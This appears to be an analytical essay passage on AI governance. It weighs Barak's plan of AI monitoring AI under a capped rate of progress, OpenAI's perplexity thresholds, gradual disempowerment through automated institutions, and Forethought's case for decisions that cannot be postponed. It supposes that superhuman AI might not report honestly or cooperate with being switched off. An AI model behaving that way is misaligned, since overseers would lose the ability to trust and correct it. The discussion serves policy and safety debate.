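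Nearly all of these people say they oppose handing the future to AI. They disagree with the view in *AI 2040* that proving AI systems are aligned would justify giving them final authority. OpenAI argues that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

### Barak's alternative and the limit it needs

Under Barak's plan, developers would use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems, and people would supervise the process. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones so that they could stop any misaligned system from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. He illustrates this with graphs of how the two groups might develop, but the graphs contain no measurements.

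Alignment and monitoring have to improve at least as fast as the systems they apply to. Barak thinks that on the current path they won't and that people will quickly lose control, so he would cap the rate of AI progress. Mowshowitz objects that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce such a cap. He argues that without a cap, the plan is to keep improving today's alignment and monitoring techniques and hope that works.

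OpenAI has suggested setting limits based on perplexity, its preferred measure, which shows how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were picking at random among eight tokens. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before they passed each threshold, and the first test would focus on whether people could still monitor the models. The time needed to show this would limit the rate of progress.

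Perplexity is an awkward measure for this purpose because, like the capability limit Pachocki proposed, it depends on the data and can miss gains from later training. Language models already predict text better than people do, so perplexity can't show how far ahead of people a model is at other things. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea and says the details will matter a lot. He would raise the limits as safety measures improved and people became more capable.

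Mowshowitz's objection is weaker on enforcement, because *AI 2040* and the MIRI draft treaty both explain how governments could count chips and monitor data centres. Governments may not adopt these measures, and better algorithms could get around them.

Those measures might not last as long as Barak's plan requires. People can stay in charge permanently only if the limit never lapses or aligned AI never loses its lead. *AI 2040* ends in a transfer of authority partly because its authors expect an agreement between governments to weaken over time.

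Barak's plan also becomes harder to distinguish from a handover as AI improves. If the trusted AI systems were far more capable than people, people would depend on them to report honestly and follow orders. People might still have the legal power to switch the systems off, but could use it only if the systems cooperated. Human control would then require the same proof of alignment as the transfer in *AI 2040*.

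Mowshowitz concludes that every alternative to a handover he has seen is either worse or unstable, unless people don't build superintelligence at all.

### Losing authority without deciding to

People could also give up control without choosing handoverism. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, the published version of Ball's lecture, describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and decide where to invest. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

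In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It depends on four premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI can replace people in these roles, and competition favours the institutions that use it.
3. As institutions need people less, voting and consumer choice have less influence over them.
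4. These losses reinforce each other, because wealth shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy.

The paper concludes that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system attacking them. Suppose a bank's employees check every loan that its AI system approves and reject one in a hundred. A rival drops the checks and offers cheaper loans, so the bank drops them too. The regulator can't keep up with millions of automated decisions and buys an AI system to supervise the banks. Legislators then rely on another AI system to assess whether the supervision works. Each step makes sense and would be easy to reverse at first, but if only one bank restored its checks, it would lose customers.

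The AI systems in this example do what their owners want, so a pause that only gave researchers time to solve alignment would not prevent this kind of loss. A pause that began once AI matched top experts could give the loss time to happen. In *AI 2040*, most Americans lose their jobs during the delay, long before the planned transfer of authority. A halt at today's level would protect people better, because AI would remain worse than them at many of these roles.

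The second premise is open to doubt, because companies can also lose money by removing people too early. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. But penalties work best when the harm is obvious and someone is clearly responsible. Few people would notice if a bank's loans or a ministry's advice slowly became worse for them.

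Responsibility would be even harder to assign if AI systems had no owners. In a separate personal essay, which Axios describes, Ball considers "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. Regulators could not punish such an agent by fining the company behind it, because there would be no such company.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, questions whether society is currently organised around human flourishing. If it isn't, people may have started losing influence long before AI arrived. This is a reasonable challenge to the idea that AI would spoil a system that works well. The danger remains, though, because people still have influence to lose, since workers can strike and governments need their taxes.

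Another objection is that people with aligned AI advisers would see the problem coming and ask for help. The advisers could warn voters and suggest laws to protect them. But the bank in the example might understand the danger and still be unable to afford the checks while its rivals did without them. A law requiring every bank to keep the checks would solve this within one country. Foreign competitors could still offer cheaper loans, so governments would face the same problem as with a pause that other countries refuse to join.

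### Which decisions cannot wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that people can't leave every other problem for AI to solve once it is safe, because some decisions can't wait that long.

The paper forecasts that AI will produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It estimates that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold each year, and that each unit of computing power supports about ten times as much AI work as the year before. The amount of AI work would therefore grow about 25-fold each year, while human research grows by less than 5%. Progress would be uneven because experiments and factories would slow some fields.

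People would still think at the same speed if technology advanced much faster. In the paper's thought experiment, the technology of the past century arrives ten times as fast, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

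According to the paper, people can't leave a problem to aligned superintelligence if the problem arrives before the superintelligence does. New biological weapons and swarms of drones might come first, and a small group might use AI to seize power. People would still have to deal with such problems during a slowdown, though they would have more time.

Other problems have solutions that work only if adopted in advance, such as an agreement to share power. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning the race to superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed half of the benefits to gambling on all or nothing. But once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to share. The paper therefore recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries now, and keeping advanced AI available to many companies and governments.

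A decision can wait if it comes up only after trustworthy AI exists and nobody can settle it irreversibly before then. Difficult philosophical questions may qualify, and Alexander expects superintelligence to answer those that have answers. Ownership of resources in space is harder to postpone, even though it seems equally remote, because the first country to reach them could claim them all. The paper recommends starting work soon on property rules for space and on rules for the rights of digital minds. Later generations could fill in the details with help from AI.

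Changes to slow institutions also have to start early. The United States would probably have to amend its constitution to let an AI system refuse a president's order to launch nuclear weapons, because the constitution makes the president commander in chief. An amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. Ratification took about three months for the fastest amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, and 202 years for the most recent one, on congressional pay.
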